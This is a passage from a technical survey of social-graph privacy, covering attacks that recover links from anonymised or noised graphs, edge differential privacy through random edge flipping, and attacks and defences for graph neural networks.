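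Choosing $r$ is the difficult part, since too few eigenvectors lose real structure and too many bring back the noise. Wu and colleagues assume that the owner adds $k$ false edges, deletes $k$ real ones and publishes $k$. On average, this changes the leading eigenvalue from $\lambda_1$ to about

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{m}\Bigr)\lambda_1 + \frac{k}{N}\lambda_0$$

where $N$ is the number of unlinked pairs in the original graph. To get $\lambda_0$, take the matrix that has a 1 for each unlinked pair, and multiply it on both sides by the leading eigenvector. A similar equation describes how $\lambda_0$ changes, so the attacker can solve the two together to estimate $\lambda_1$. The attacker then raises $r$ until the leading eigenvalue of the rebuilt graph stops getting closer to this estimate.

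Wu and colleagues tested the method on three networks after replacing 40% of the edges. The table shows clustering, measured as the share of two-step paths that belong to a triangle.

| Network | Original | After random changes | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political books (105 nodes) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Enron employees (151 nodes) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Political blogs (1,222 nodes) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

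Recovering statistics is easier than recovering links. On the books and Enron networks, the rebuilt graph had a higher share of false edges than the released one for every value of $r$. On the blogs network, the share was slightly lower in the rebuilt graph for some values.

Wu and colleagues explain that individual links depend on many minor eigenvectors, which the attacker discards along with the noise. In the blogs network, 348 of the 1,222 eigenvectors are needed to account for 95% of the adjacency matrix, measured by its squared entries. In the simplest of the artificial versions they built of this network, 16 eigenvectors were enough, and only 5% of the edges in the rebuilt graph were false. The attack is therefore a concern for owners of graphs that consist of a few dense communities. For most social networks, it mainly helps honest analysts who want to correct their statistics.

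### Judging links by similarity

An attacker can use similarity scores to learn more about individual links. Ying studies the same kind of random change, in which the owner replaces $k$ of the $m$ edges. An attacker with no other evidence should assign each visible link a probability of $1-k/m$ of being real. Ying's attacker improves on this estimate by grouping node pairs according to a similarity score, such as their number of common neighbours in the released graph.

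For each group, the attacker needs the share of pairs that were linked in the original graph, $\rho$. The released graph shows only the share that are linked now, $q$, but the attacker can correct for the noise:

$$\rho \approx \frac{q - p_{\text{add}}}{1 - p_{\text{del}} - p_{\text{add}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{del}} = k/m$ is the chance that the owner deleted a given real edge, and $p_{\text{add}} = k/N$ is the chance that an unlinked pair received a false one. By Bayes' rule, a visible link in the group is real with probability

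$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{visible}) = \frac{(1-p_{\text{del}})\,\rho}{(1-p_{\text{del}})\,\rho + p_{\text{add}}(1-\rho)}$$

On the books network, with 200 of the 441 edges replaced, an attacker who ignores similarity assigns each visible link a 0.55 probability of being genuine. An attacker who uses common neighbours assigns a higher probability to links whose ends share more than two neighbours, which are about a third of the visible links.

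The next table shows how often the attacker's best guesses were real links. "Top 10%" means the attacker made $0.1m$ guesses, and "top 50%" means $0.5m$. Guessing without using similarity would be right about 50% of the time with half the edges replaced, and about 30% with 70% replaced.

| Network | Half replaced: top 10% / top 50% | 70% replaced: top 10% / top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Political books | 85% / 43% | 45% / 28% |
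| Enron employees | 86% / 49% | 41% / 28% |
| University email | 96% / 49% | 70% / 27% |
| Political blogs | 98% / 50% | 87% / 22% |

The attack identifies a small set of links with high confidence, but has no advantage once the attacker has made $0.5m$ guesses. People who share many friends are the most exposed. Even after the owner had replaced 70% of the links in the blogs network, an attacker could be right about 87% of the top tenth. An owner who told everyone that "only 30% of visible links are real" would falsely reassure these people.

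### Finding false edges with random walks

Counting common neighbours misses people who move in the same circles without sharing a direct friend. Zhang, Humbert and colleagues, in *Towards Plausible Graph Anonymization*, a later version of *CTRL+Z*, use random walks to capture more of each person's surroundings. Their attacker has only the released graph and knows which method the owner used. The attack has four steps:

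1. The attacker starts 80 random walks from each user. Each walk takes 100 steps, moving to a randomly chosen friend every time.
2. The attacker trains a model to give each user $u$ a list of numbers, $f(u)$. Two users get similar lists if the same people tend to appear within ten places of them on the walks.
3. The attacker scores each visible edge by the cosine similarity of its ends, which Zhang and colleagues call its plausibility:

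$$s(u,v) = \frac{f(u) \cdot f(v)}{\lVert f(u) \rVert \, \lVert f(v) \rVert}$$

4. The attacker fits two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to the scores, one for real edges and one for false ones, and deletes every edge that is more likely to be false.

The last step requires no examples of false edges. The attacker starts with two random curves and uses them to calculate the probability that each edge is false:

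$$P(\text{false} \mid s) = \frac{w_1\, \mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{w_0\, \mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0) + w_1\, \mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the estimated shares of real and false edges. The attacker refits both curves using these probabilities as weights and repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing. On the larger Facebook graph with $k=50$, the scores of real edges centred on about 0.6 and those of false edges on about 0.05.

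Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on k-degree anonymity and the Sala method, using the Enron network and the two Facebook graphs described earlier. Each cell gives the AUC, then the precision and recall after the attacker deletes the suspected edges.

| Method and setting | Larger Facebook | Enron | Smaller Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-degree anonymity, $k=50$ | 0.967 / 55% / 77% | 0.960 / 71% / 87% | 0.975 / 78% / 98% |
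| k-degree anonymity, $k=100$ | 0.965 / 63% / 88% | 0.940 / 80% / 86% | 0.939 / 80% / 93% |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=100$ | 0.960 / 49% / 94% | 0.863 / 52% / 93% | 0.982 / 87% / 83% |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=10$ | 0.930 / 95% / 83% | 0.823 / 73% / 93% | 0.971 / 95% / 68% |

When two intermediate settings are included, the AUC was above 0.95 in 11 of 18 tests. The main exception was the Sala method on Enron, where the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. The random walks also did much better than simple counts. On the larger Facebook graph at $k=50$, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the real edges, the random walks caught 93% of the false edges, while counting common neighbours caught 56%.

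The results are for a well-prepared attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested which list length worked best and chose 128 numbers for k-degree anonymity and 512 for the Sala method. A real attacker does not know which edges are false, so they would have to find the best length on another graph.

### How much of the original comes back

Precision and recall do not directly measure how close the attacker gets to the original graph, so they are more informative when combined with the shares of edges added and deleted.

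The attack worked best on the larger Facebook graph with the Sala method at $\varepsilon=10$. It removed 83% of the false links and only about 6% of the real ones, which cut the share of false links from 55% to about 18%. An attacker could use the result as a rough copy of the original graph.

On Enron at the same setting, the attack deleted 93% of the false links but also about 78% of the real ones. For every 100 links in the original network, the recovered graph was missing about 78 and contained about 15 false ones, for a total of about 93 errors. An empty graph would have 100. The attack's precision was 73%, meaning that 73% of the links it deleted were false. This is only slightly above the 69% expected from deleting links at random, because 69% of the visible links were false.

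With k-degree anonymity at $k=50$, only 4% of the links in the larger Facebook graph were false. The attack reduced this to about 1%, but deleted almost as many real links as false ones. The average error in users' degrees fell only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50. It fell more on the smaller Facebook graph at $k=100$, from 16.0 to 11.6. An attacker who looks for a target by degree would still have to allow for some error.

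A method that replaces links using short random walks was harder to reverse, with an AUC of about 0.7. It replaced 92% of the links in the larger Facebook graph, so there was little left to recover.

### Making false edges plausible

Owners can respond by choosing false edges that look real. Zhang and colleagues first score the plausibility of every edge in the original graph and fit a Gaussian curve to the scores. When a user needs false edges, the owner scores every candidate edge from that user, then draws from them at random, favouring those whose scores are common among real edges.

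Zhang and colleagues point out in their slides that always choosing the most plausible candidates would make the distribution of scores look unnatural, which could reveal the false edges.

The table shows the attack's AUC before and after this change.

| Method and setting | Larger Facebook | Enron | Smaller Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-degree anonymity, $k=50$ | 0.967 → 0.628 | 0.960 → 0.677 | 0.975 → 0.939 |
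| k-degree anonymity, $k=100$ | 0.965 → 0.702 | 0.940 → 0.753 | 0.939 → 0.896 |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=100$ | 0.960 → 0.890 | 0.863 → 0.806 | 0.982 → 0.719 |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=10$ | 0.930 → 0.853 | 0.823 → 0.724 | 0.971 → 0.723 |

The AUC fell in every test, but the attack still did better than guessing. K-degree anonymity on the smaller Facebook graph barely benefited, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the graph is too small for such large values of $k$, which require many false edges. They also found that the new false edges were still somewhat less plausible than real ones, because few unlinked pairs look like friends.

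The six-person graph shows how anonymity and plausibility can conflict. F needs another friend, and only B and C already share a friend with F. Linking F to either would look natural, but it would give that person five friends and make them identifiable by degree.

Plausible edges usually improved utility as well, because they connect people within the same part of the graph. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the changed graph preserved each user's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for people with well-connected friends. On the larger Facebook graph at $k=50$, the similarity to the original scores rose from 0.836 to 0.985. There were exceptions, such as the smaller Facebook graph at $k=100$, where the similarity of the degree distribution fell from 0.730 to 0.695. Zhang and colleagues also report that using plausible edges reduced the success of re-identification by up to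 30%.

These tests used the original attack, not one adapted to the remedy. An attacker who knows about the remedy could also learn from the false links. If the owner joins only people who are close in the original graph, a visible link shows that two people probably belong to the same social circle, even if they are not friends.

### Why deleted edges are harder to recover

Zhang and colleagues do not try to restore deleted edges, since the methods they attack mainly add edges. Restoring deleted edges would also be much harder than finding false ones, because an attacker would have to search all the unlinked pairs of nodes instead of just the visible links.

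On the larger Facebook graph at $k=50$, about one visible edge in 25 is false. With a strict cut-off, the random-walk attack caught 59% of the false edges and wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones, so about 71% of the flagged edges were false. The owner also deleted about 15,500 edges, which make up about one in 130,000 of the two billion unlinked pairs. An attack on deleted edges with the same error rates would find about 9,200 of them and wrongly flag 20 million other pairs.

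Ying gives the corresponding formula for a pair with no visible link:

$$P(\text{linked originally} \mid \text{not visible}) = \frac{p_{\text{del}}\,\rho}{p_{\text{del}}\,\rho + (1-p_{\text{add}})(1-\rho)}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the political blogs network with half of its links replaced. The second row uses the average for the whole network, where 2.2% of pairs are linked.

| Share of similar pairs linked originally ($\rho$) | Visible link is real | Pair with no visible link was linked |
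|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2.2% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |

Ying proved that a visible link is at least as likely to be real as a missing link with the same similarity score, unless the owner replaces more than a fraction $1-r$ of the edges, where $r$ is the graph's density. In a sparse network, this exception requires replacing nearly all the edges.

This asymmetry protects the graph as a whole much better than it protects a particular pair. An attacker who already suspects a link between two people does not have to search two billion pairs. If similar pairs are linked half the time, seeing no link should lower the attacker's estimate that these two are linked only from 50% to 34%. In the six-person graph, BC was likewise the most suspicious missing link after it was deleted.

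### What removing noise does to differential privacy

The guarantee of edge differential privacy covers the released output and anything an attacker computes from that output alone, so removing false edges or dropping minor eigenvectors cannot weaken it. Zhang and colleagues accept this, although their attack on the Sala method halved the average error in the degree-pair counts on the larger Facebook graph at $\varepsilon=10$. They suggest that the method adds some randomness its guarantee does not need, for example when it builds a graph from the noisy counts.

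The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a single edge exists. If an attacker knows every other edge in the graph and thinks there is a 50% chance that B and C are friends, no analysis of the output can raise that estimate above 73% when $\varepsilon=1$. When $\varepsilon=10$, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee can hold and still give B and C almost no protection.

It also does not stop an attacker from using the rest of the graph. In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a released graph reveal an edge. They took pairs of graphs that differed in one edge, generated 10,000 private releases from each graph, and tried to tell the two sets apart. One test used only whether the edge appeared in the release. The others excluded that edge and used its surroundings, analysed with either standard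 statistics or a GNN. They then calculated a lower bound on the privacy loss, which should not exceed $\varepsilon$ if the guarantee holds.

Under randomised response, which reports each possible edge truthfully with a known probability, nearly all the evidence was in the edge itself. At $\varepsilon=5$, the first test showed an average privacy loss of about 4.6 on both test networks, while the surroundings revealed almost nothing. PrivGraph instead builds a new graph from noisy summaries of the original graph's communities. On a network of 34 karate club members, its privacy loss at $\varepsilon=5$ was 0.25 from the edge itself and 0.19 from the edge's surroundings, measured with the GNN. On an email network, none of the tests found any loss, but they covered only 30 of the 745 edges.

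These results are consistent with Ying's attack, which relies on an edge's surroundings. Fatima and colleagues kept all the other edges fixed, so the surroundings could reveal only traces left by the edge itself. A real attacker can also use the surroundings to estimate how likely two people were to be friends in the first place, and edge differential privacy does not prevent that inference.

Attackers may also be able to recover edges from one kind of data when the noise was added to another. *ReconXF* (2025) studies owners who add noise to nodes' features and labels but release explanations of a GNN's predictions. Existing attacks failed to reconstruct the graph from the noisy data, but an attack that first removed some of the noise did better. *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) presents a similar attack that uses a neural network trained to remove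 noise from the explanations themselves.

Finally, a privacy guarantee holds only if the software implements it correctly. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, checked the published code of PrivDPR, a method designed to hide whether any one node is present. They ran it many times on pairs of graphs that differed in one node and found that the outputs were easier to tell apart than the claimed $\varepsilon$ allows. The violation also appeared on real graphs. Ordinary attacks can miss such a fault because they test whether someone can exploit a particular output, not whether the output probabilities satisfy the guarantee.

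## Random edge flipping and edge differential privacy

Reversal attacks rely on differences between the edges an owner added and the real ones. An owner can randomly choose which pairs of nodes to change and publish the exact probabilities. An attacker who knows the method still can't see which pairs the owner changed, and can only calculate how likely a particular edge is to be real.

Survey researchers have long used random flipping for sensitive questions. Suppose each person secretly rolls a die and gives the opposite of the true answer on a six. The researcher cannot be sure that any single "yes" is true, but can correct the total because on average one answer in six is false. Random edge flipping does the same in a graph, where the question is whether two nodes share an edge.

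### From a flip probability to a guarantee

Randomised response reports whether each pair of nodes is linked. Each report is true with probability $1-\pi$ and false with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. With $\pi = 0$ the output is the original graph, and with $\pi = 1/2$ it is pure noise.

If two versions of the six-person graph differ only in whether they contain the edge BC, the other pairs cannot help anyone tell them apart. The released graph contains BC with probability $1-\pi$ if the original has the edge and $\pi$ if it doesn't, a ratio of $(1-\pi)/\pi$. If the released graph lacks BC, the ratio is $\pi/(1-\pi)$.

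Edge differential privacy limits this ratio. A random method $M$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr[M(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(G') \in S]$$

for every two graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ in one edge, and every set $S$ of possible outputs. Setting $(1-\pi)/\pi = e^{\varepsilon}$ gives the smallest flip probability that meets the condition:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This is 27% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.67% for $\varepsilon = 5$.

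By Bayes' rule, the same ratio limits what an attacker can conclude about BC:

$$\frac{P(\text{BC} \mid \text{output})}{P(\text{no BC} \mid \text{output})} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{P(\text{BC})}{P(\text{no BC})}$$

An attacker who initially gives BC a 1% chance can raise that to at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon = 1$ and at most 60% when $\varepsilon = 5$. These bounds treat the other edges as fixed, so they do not limit what an attacker such as Ying's can infer from those edges.

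### Correcting for the noise

*Differentially Private Exponential Random Graphs* (Karwa, Slavković and Krivitsky, 2014) assumes that the owner publishes $\pi$, because analysts need it to separate the noise from the data. The test network has 50 girls at a Scottish school, with 39 friendships among 1,225 pairs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a released copy would contain about 29 real friendships and 319 false ones. An analyst who took it at face value would conclude that the average girl had 14 friends instead of 1.6.

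If the released graph has $m'$ edges among $N$ pairs, a better estimate of the original number is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{m' - \pi N}{1-2\pi}$$

For the school network this gives 39 on average, but the standard deviation is 34, so a single release is a poor guide even to the total. The relative error is much smaller with larger graphs and weaker privacy. For 10,000 people with 50,000 friendships at $\varepsilon = 5$, the standard deviation is about 580, or just over 1% of the total.

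Karwa and colleagues applied the same idea to a statistical model of how friendships form. Their method treats the original graph as missing data and weights the possible originals by how likely each was to produce the released graph. Fitting the model this way gave results closer to those from the original graph than ignoring the noise did.

### Why later processing cannot weaken the guarantee

Suppose an attacker runs a program on the released graph to remove false edges. Each possible result comes from some set of released graphs, and the definition limits how much the edge BC can change the probability of any such set. The result is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with BC in the original graph as without it. This holds for any program that uses the released graph but has no further access to the original.

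Training a GNN counts as such a program. Wu and colleagues, who designed the LinkTeller attack, add the noise once and then use the same noisy graph for training and for answering queries. An attacker can then learn no more from any number of queries than from the noisy graph itself, so even a perfect version of LinkTeller would recover only the noisy edges. An owner who trained on the noisy graph but answered queries using the real one would lose this protection.

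Drawing fresh noise for a second release also weakens the guarantee. The two ratios multiply, so the limit becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$. After many releases, an attacker could check which edges appear most often.

Randomised response does not require a trusted owner. *Signal Recovery from Random Dot-Product Graphs Under Local Differential Privacy* (Vishwanath and Hehir, 2025) studies a version in which people randomise their own links before sending them to anyone. The people are numbered, and each reports only on pairs with higher-numbered people, so every pair is randomised exactly once.

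### Why most released edges can be false

A flip probability of 0.67% sounds small, but it applies to every pair, and in most graphs nearly all pairs are unlinked. Take a network of 10,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, which has 49,995,000 pairs. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the expected numbers are:

$$\text{real edges kept} = 50{,}000 \times 0.9933 \approx 49{,}700$$

$$\text{false edges added} = 49{,}945{,}000 \times 0.0067 \approx 334{,}000$$

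Only 13% of the released edges are real, and the average degree rises from 10 to 77. The limit on the attacker's odds also gives 13%. About one pair in 1,000 has an edge, so the initial odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by $e^5$, about 148, gives odds of about 0.15, or a probability of 13%.

For half the released edges to be real, $e^{\varepsilon}$ would have to be about 999, or $\varepsilon = 6.9$. If the network doubled in size and people kept the same number of friends, the density would halve and $\varepsilon$ would have to rise by 0.7. Vishwanath and Hehir show more generally that flipping destroys a graph's sparsity unless $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $\log(1/\text{density})$.

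Small, dense examples make flipping look much less damaging. More than half the pairs in the six-person graph have an edge, so even at $\varepsilon = 1$ about 76% of the released edges would be real.

### EdgeRand and LapGraph

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of adding noise to a graph before training a GNN. EdgeRand, which they adapted from earlier work on clustering, selects each pair of nodes with probability $s$ and replaces its entry in the adjacency matrix with a random 0 or 1. The replacement differs from the original entry half the time, so each entry flips with probability $s/2$. Setting $s = 2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ makes EdgeRand identical to randomised response.

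LapGraph is their own method, designed to keep the graph sparse. It has three steps:

1. The owner spends a small part of the privacy budget on a noisy count of the edges, $T$.
2. The owner adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to the entry for each pair, using the rest of the budget.
3. The owner turns the $T$ largest entries into edges and discards the others.

The noisy count is accurate for a large graph because one edge changes the true count by only 1, so the added noise is small compared with the thousands of edges. The third step uses only noisy numbers, so it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

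Keeping the number of edges stable does not preserve the original edges. The next table shows the expected results for the network of 10,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, assuming that LapGraph's first step uses a negligible part of the privacy budget and gets the edge count right.

| $\varepsilon$ | EdgeRand: real / false edges | Share real | LapGraph: real / false edges | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
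| 1 | 36,600 / 13,432,000 | 0.3% | 140 / 49,900 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 47,600 / 2,369,000 | 2% | 1,000 / 49,000 | 2% |
| 5 | 49,700 / 334,000 | 13% | 6,500 / 43,500 | 13% |
| 7 | 50,000 / 45,500 | 52% | 26,100 / 23,900 | 52% |
| 9 | 50,000 / 6,200 | 89% | 41,200 / 8,800 | 82% |

At $\varepsilon = 5$, an edge in the graph produced by either EdgeRand or LapGraph has a 13% chance of being real. EdgeRand keeps nearly all the real edges but adds many false ones, while LapGraph loses 87% of the real edges. LapGraph's main advantage is that its graph fits in memory. On the large Flickr graph, EdgeRand produced so many edges at $\varepsilon \le 4$ that training ran out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card.

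### Attack success and model accuracy

Wu and colleagues ran LinkTeller against GNNs trained with both methods, for each integer $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10. The attack's F1 score was close to zero at the smallest values of $\varepsilon$ and close to its score against an unprotected model at the largest.

They also proved that the attack's precision is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the density of edges among the nodes under attack. If 1% of pairs have an edge, this limit guarantees precision below 2% only when $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.69. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the limit for such a graph is above 100%, so it does not restrict the attack's precision. Models with weaker formal guarantees may still resist the attack in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ by experiment as well, although an experiment with LinkTeller measures protection only against that attack.

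To judge how much accuracy was lost to privacy, they compared each private GNN with a model that uses only the nodes' features. That model reveals nothing about the edges because it never sees them, so a private GNN is worth using only if it is more accurate. On the graph of Russian Twitch users, the private GNN was still more accurate at $\varepsilon = 7$, and the attack had limited success, especially against nodes with few links. In most cases, however, an unprotected GNN was only slightly more accurate than the features-only model, and almost any noise strong enough to stop the attack reduced accuracy by far more than the edges had improved it. On the protein graphs in PPI, the features-only model was more accurate even before noise was added, so the owner had no reason to use the edges.

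EdgeRand generally gave better accuracy than LapGraph at large $\varepsilon$, but LapGraph resisted the attack better. This may be because LapGraph drops many real edges at settings where EdgeRand keeps nearly all of them, as shown in the table above.

Before the owner added noise, the attack worked about equally well on nodes with few links and on well-connected ones. Afterwards, nodes with few links were harder to attack. Both methods add about the same number of false links to each kind of node, and on nodes with few links the false links outnumber the real ones. Wu and colleagues found that the GNN's F1 score did not fall faster for nodes with few links than for others as the noise increased.

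### Protecting an edge is not protecting a person

Edge differential privacy compares graphs that differ in a single edge. If two graphs differ in ten edges, an attacker can combine the evidence from all ten, and the limit on the ratio rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{10\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 even at $\varepsilon = 1$. The guarantee therefore gives little protection to a fact that shows up in many of a person's links, such as whether they belong to a group.

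It does not hide popularity either. In the network of 10,000 people at $\varepsilon = 5$, someone with ten friends appears to have about 77, give or take eight, while someone with 500 appears to have about 560. An attacker who knows their target is by far the most popular person in the network can find them at once.

Node differential privacy is a stronger guarantee because it compares graphs that differ in one person and all of that person's links, so it also covers popularity and group membership. It is harder to achieve because one person could be linked to everyone else. To give 10,000 people node-level protection at $\varepsilon = 1$ through edge flipping, the owner would have to divide the budget among 9,999 possible links. The flip probability would then be 49.998%, and almost no information about the original graph would remain.

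Large-scale structure also survives edge flipping. If two people had a probability $p$ of being linked, the probability that the released graph links them is

$$p' = \pi + (1-2\pi)\,p$$

If a graph has two communities of 1,000 people, with links between 20% of pairs within a community and 2% of pairs across communities, random edge flipping at $\varepsilon = 1$ changes these shares to 36% and 28%. A typical member then has about 361 visible links to their own community and 278 to the other. This difference of 83 is four times its standard deviation, so an attacker who can tell the communities apart can assign nearly everyone to the correct one.

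Vishwanath and Hehir prove a broader result for graphs in which each node has a hidden position and the positions of two nodes determine their chance of a link. Flipping edges shrinks these positions by a known factor and adds a coordinate that is the same for every node. Anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can adjust for both changes and, if the graph is large and dense enough, estimate the positions accurately. This is useful to researchers, but also to someone looking for an isolated community to target.

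### Inferring the topology from a private GNN

*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edge-private GNNs hide the overall pattern of connections. The attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the nodes' features and the number of edges in the part of the graph under attack. It scores every pair of nodes by how similar their outputs are or how much they influence each other, then predicts edges between the top-scoring pairs, up to the known number of edges.

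They measured leakage as the number of edges in both the real and the inferred graph, divided by the number in either. If each graph has 160 edges and they share 80, the leakage is 80/240, or 33%. The targets were connected groups of 100 nodes.

The influence attack recovered every edge of the target groups from an unprotected GCN. The next table gives the highest leakage from any of the three attacks, followed by the model's accuracy, on the citation graph Cora and on Emory, a much denser social network.

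| $\varepsilon$ | Cora, EdgeRand | Cora, LapGraph | Emory, EdgeRand | Emory, LapGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% / 30.0% | 2.4% / 23.8% | 23.6% / 27.2% | 12.5% / 27.2% |
| 3 | 22.6% / 30.0% | 3.0% / 24.4% | 66.4% / 51.9% | 30.6% / 50.4% |
| 5 | 71.1% / 60.4% | 17.5% / 30.3% | 92.9% / 83.7% | 80.8% / 80.9% |
| 7 | 96.2% / 74.0% | 72.2% / 61.6% | 99.0% / 89.1% | 95.3% / 87.1% |
| 9 | 100.0% / 81.3% | 96.4% / 77.7% | 99.8% / 90.3% | 97.8% / 88.7% |
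| No noise | 100.0% / 83.4% | 100.0% / 83.4% | 100.0% / 90.7% | 100.0% / 90.7% |

No setting of either method gave both low leakage and good accuracy. The private GNNs on Cora at $\varepsilon = 1$ were so inaccurate that they may have put most papers in the same class.

Fu and colleagues say leakage is high because the noise often leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. For EdgeRand on Cora, counting the false edges gives a more exact explanation. Random guessing had a leakage of 1.66%, which implies that a typical target group had about 160 edges among its 4,950 pairs. At $\varepsilon = 5$, flipping adds only about 32 false edges. An attacker who recovered the noisy group perfectly and kept 160 of its edges at random would have a leakage of about 71%, the same as in the experiment. The same calculation gives 95% at $\varepsilon = 7$ and 25% at $\varepsilon = 3$, also close to the measured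 values.

The attack therefore did not break the guarantee. Connected groups are far denser than the whole graph, so real edges easily outnumber false ones inside them. An owner who calculates the share of false edges from the whole graph's density will overestimate how well a close-knit group is protected.

Fu and colleagues also tested four other edge-private methods at $\varepsilon = 7$. One of them, GAP, adds noise to the combined features of each node's neighbours instead of to the graph. It limited leakage on Cora to 4.6%, but its accuracy was only 59.5%.

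### Training on a graph with no real edges

Fu and colleagues' own defence, Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR), trains the released model on a synthetic graph that has the same nodes but none of the original edges. The owner builds it as follows:

1. The owner trains a GNN on the real graph and records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. The owner removes all the edges and begins training a new GNN on the nodes alone.
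3. The owner calculates how adding each possible edge would affect the new GNN's ability to match the recorded predictions, taking into account how the edge would change its training.
4. The owner adds the most helpful edge that does not exist in the real graph, trains the new GNN for one more step, and returns to step 3 until the synthetic graph has the chosen number of edges.

With a GCN on Cora, the influence attack's leakage fell from 100% to 0.8%, the highest leakage from any attack was 3.0%, and accuracy did not change. On Emory, the highest leakage was 12.5%, close to the 10.1% that random guessing achieves on such a dense graph. Across three types of GNN and three graphs, the largest relative loss of accuracy was 0.87%. The synthetic graph can also be small, since 3% of the original number of edges was enough on Emory.

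An attacker who knows the method can first infer the synthetic edges, rule out those pairs, and then attack again. This raised leakage by at most 0.4 percentage points. Ruling out a few thousand pairs does not help much because a graph like Cora has 3.7 million node pairs.

PGR protects less well against attacks that rely on similarity between nodes' features. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, a version of He and colleagues' attack was right 66% of the time on Cora, down from 85%. The synthetic graph keeps the nodes' original features, and papers that cite each other often have similar ones.

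The rule against real edges also prevents PGR from satisfying edge differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$, because an attacker who sees an edge in the synthetic graph knows for certain that the pair was unlinked in the original. Fu and colleagues therefore offer another version, DP-PGR, which starts from the output of an edge-private method. Depending on that method, DP-PGR either avoids the edges of a noisy graph instead of the real one or drops the rule. They report that this combines a formal guarantee with low leakage, though the owner has to accept a private model's predictions as the training target.

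PGR is designed for releasing a model that classifies nodes. A sociologist could not use its synthetic graph to study friendships, because every friendship in it is false.

### When linked nodes are dissimilar

Many link-inference attacks rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. Some graphs show heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ. For example, every link in a network of buyers and sellers joins a buyer to a seller, so similar predictions for two users are evidence against a link.

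*Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how well attackers can reconstruct the training graph in both situations, using nine datasets that included citation, web, air-traffic and chemical graphs. Leakage depended on the combination of graph and model design. In heterophilic graphs, labels were unreliable evidence of edges, but the hidden-layer values of models designed for such graphs could reveal more about the edges than the final predictions did. An owner who tests a defence only by comparing predictions could therefore miss a serious leak.

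The attack assumes white-box access, which means that the attacker has the trained weights and any features, labels, hidden-layer values or predictions that the owner has exposed. The attacker guesses the adjacency matrix, runs the model on it, and compares the results with the exposed values at each layer. The attacker then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the guess so that the results move closer to the exposed values. For strongly heterophilic graphs, another version of the attack favours links between nodes with different predicted labels. The attacks recovered edges more accurately than earlier methods, with the largest relative gains on heterophilic graphs.

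When Zhou and colleagues averaged the attacker's similarity scores from several sources, the attack often worked little better than with fewer sources, and sometimes worse. The scores overlap and have different scales, so a weak source can outweigh a strong one.

Their defence trains the GNN to classify nodes while penalising dependence between its internal representations and the edges, and randomly drops edges during training. A second penalty applies to links between dissimilar nodes. The defence made reconstruction less accurate, with only a small loss in classification accuracy. The protection is empirical, because the penalty uses approximate measures of dependence that do not limit what a different attack could find.

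Edge differential privacy does not depend on whether linked nodes are similar, because randomised response flips every pair with the same probability. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that such guarantees do not directly limit how much of a graph an attacker can reconstruct. An attacker who knows that buyers link only to sellers can rule out every other pair before looking at any data. The remaining pairs are much more likely to be linked, so a larger share of the visible edges among them is real.

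## Random changes that keep more of the graph's structure

Random edge flipping treats every pair of nodes alike, so in a sparse graph nearly all its changes are false links between unrelated people. The data owner can preserve more of the graph's structure by choosing false links from each person's surroundings, by changing links only partly, or by removing most of the false links after flipping. The owner can also add noise to a summary of the graph and build a new graph from it. Only some of these methods still guarantee edge differential privacy.

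### Replacing links by random walks

*Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems*, by Mittal, Papamanthou and Song, uses short random walks to choose replacement links. If $u$ and $v$ are friends, the owner starts at $v$, takes $t-1$ random steps, and links $u$ to the node where the walk ends. If that node is $u$ or already has a link to $u$, the owner tries again, up to a fixed limit. Each friendship produces two walks, one from each end, so the owner keeps about half of the new links.

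With $t=2$, each replacement is a friend of a friend. F's only friend in the six-person graph is E, so F gets a link to B or C and the link EF disappears. Nguyen, Imine and Rusinowitch (2014), in *Anonymizing Social Graphs via Uncertainty Semantics*, analysed a simpler version that never retries and can keep every new link with probability 1/2. Their formula gives the expected number of links between $i$ and $j$ at $t=2$ as

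$$\sum_{z \in N(i) \cap N(j)} \frac{1}{d_z}$$

which is the resource-allocation score used in link prediction. B and C have the highest score in the graph, 1.33, and a link between them appears in 78% of releases. The figure would be the same if they were not friends, because it depends only on the friends they share. B and C can therefore deny the link, but the owner cannot keep it out of the released graph.

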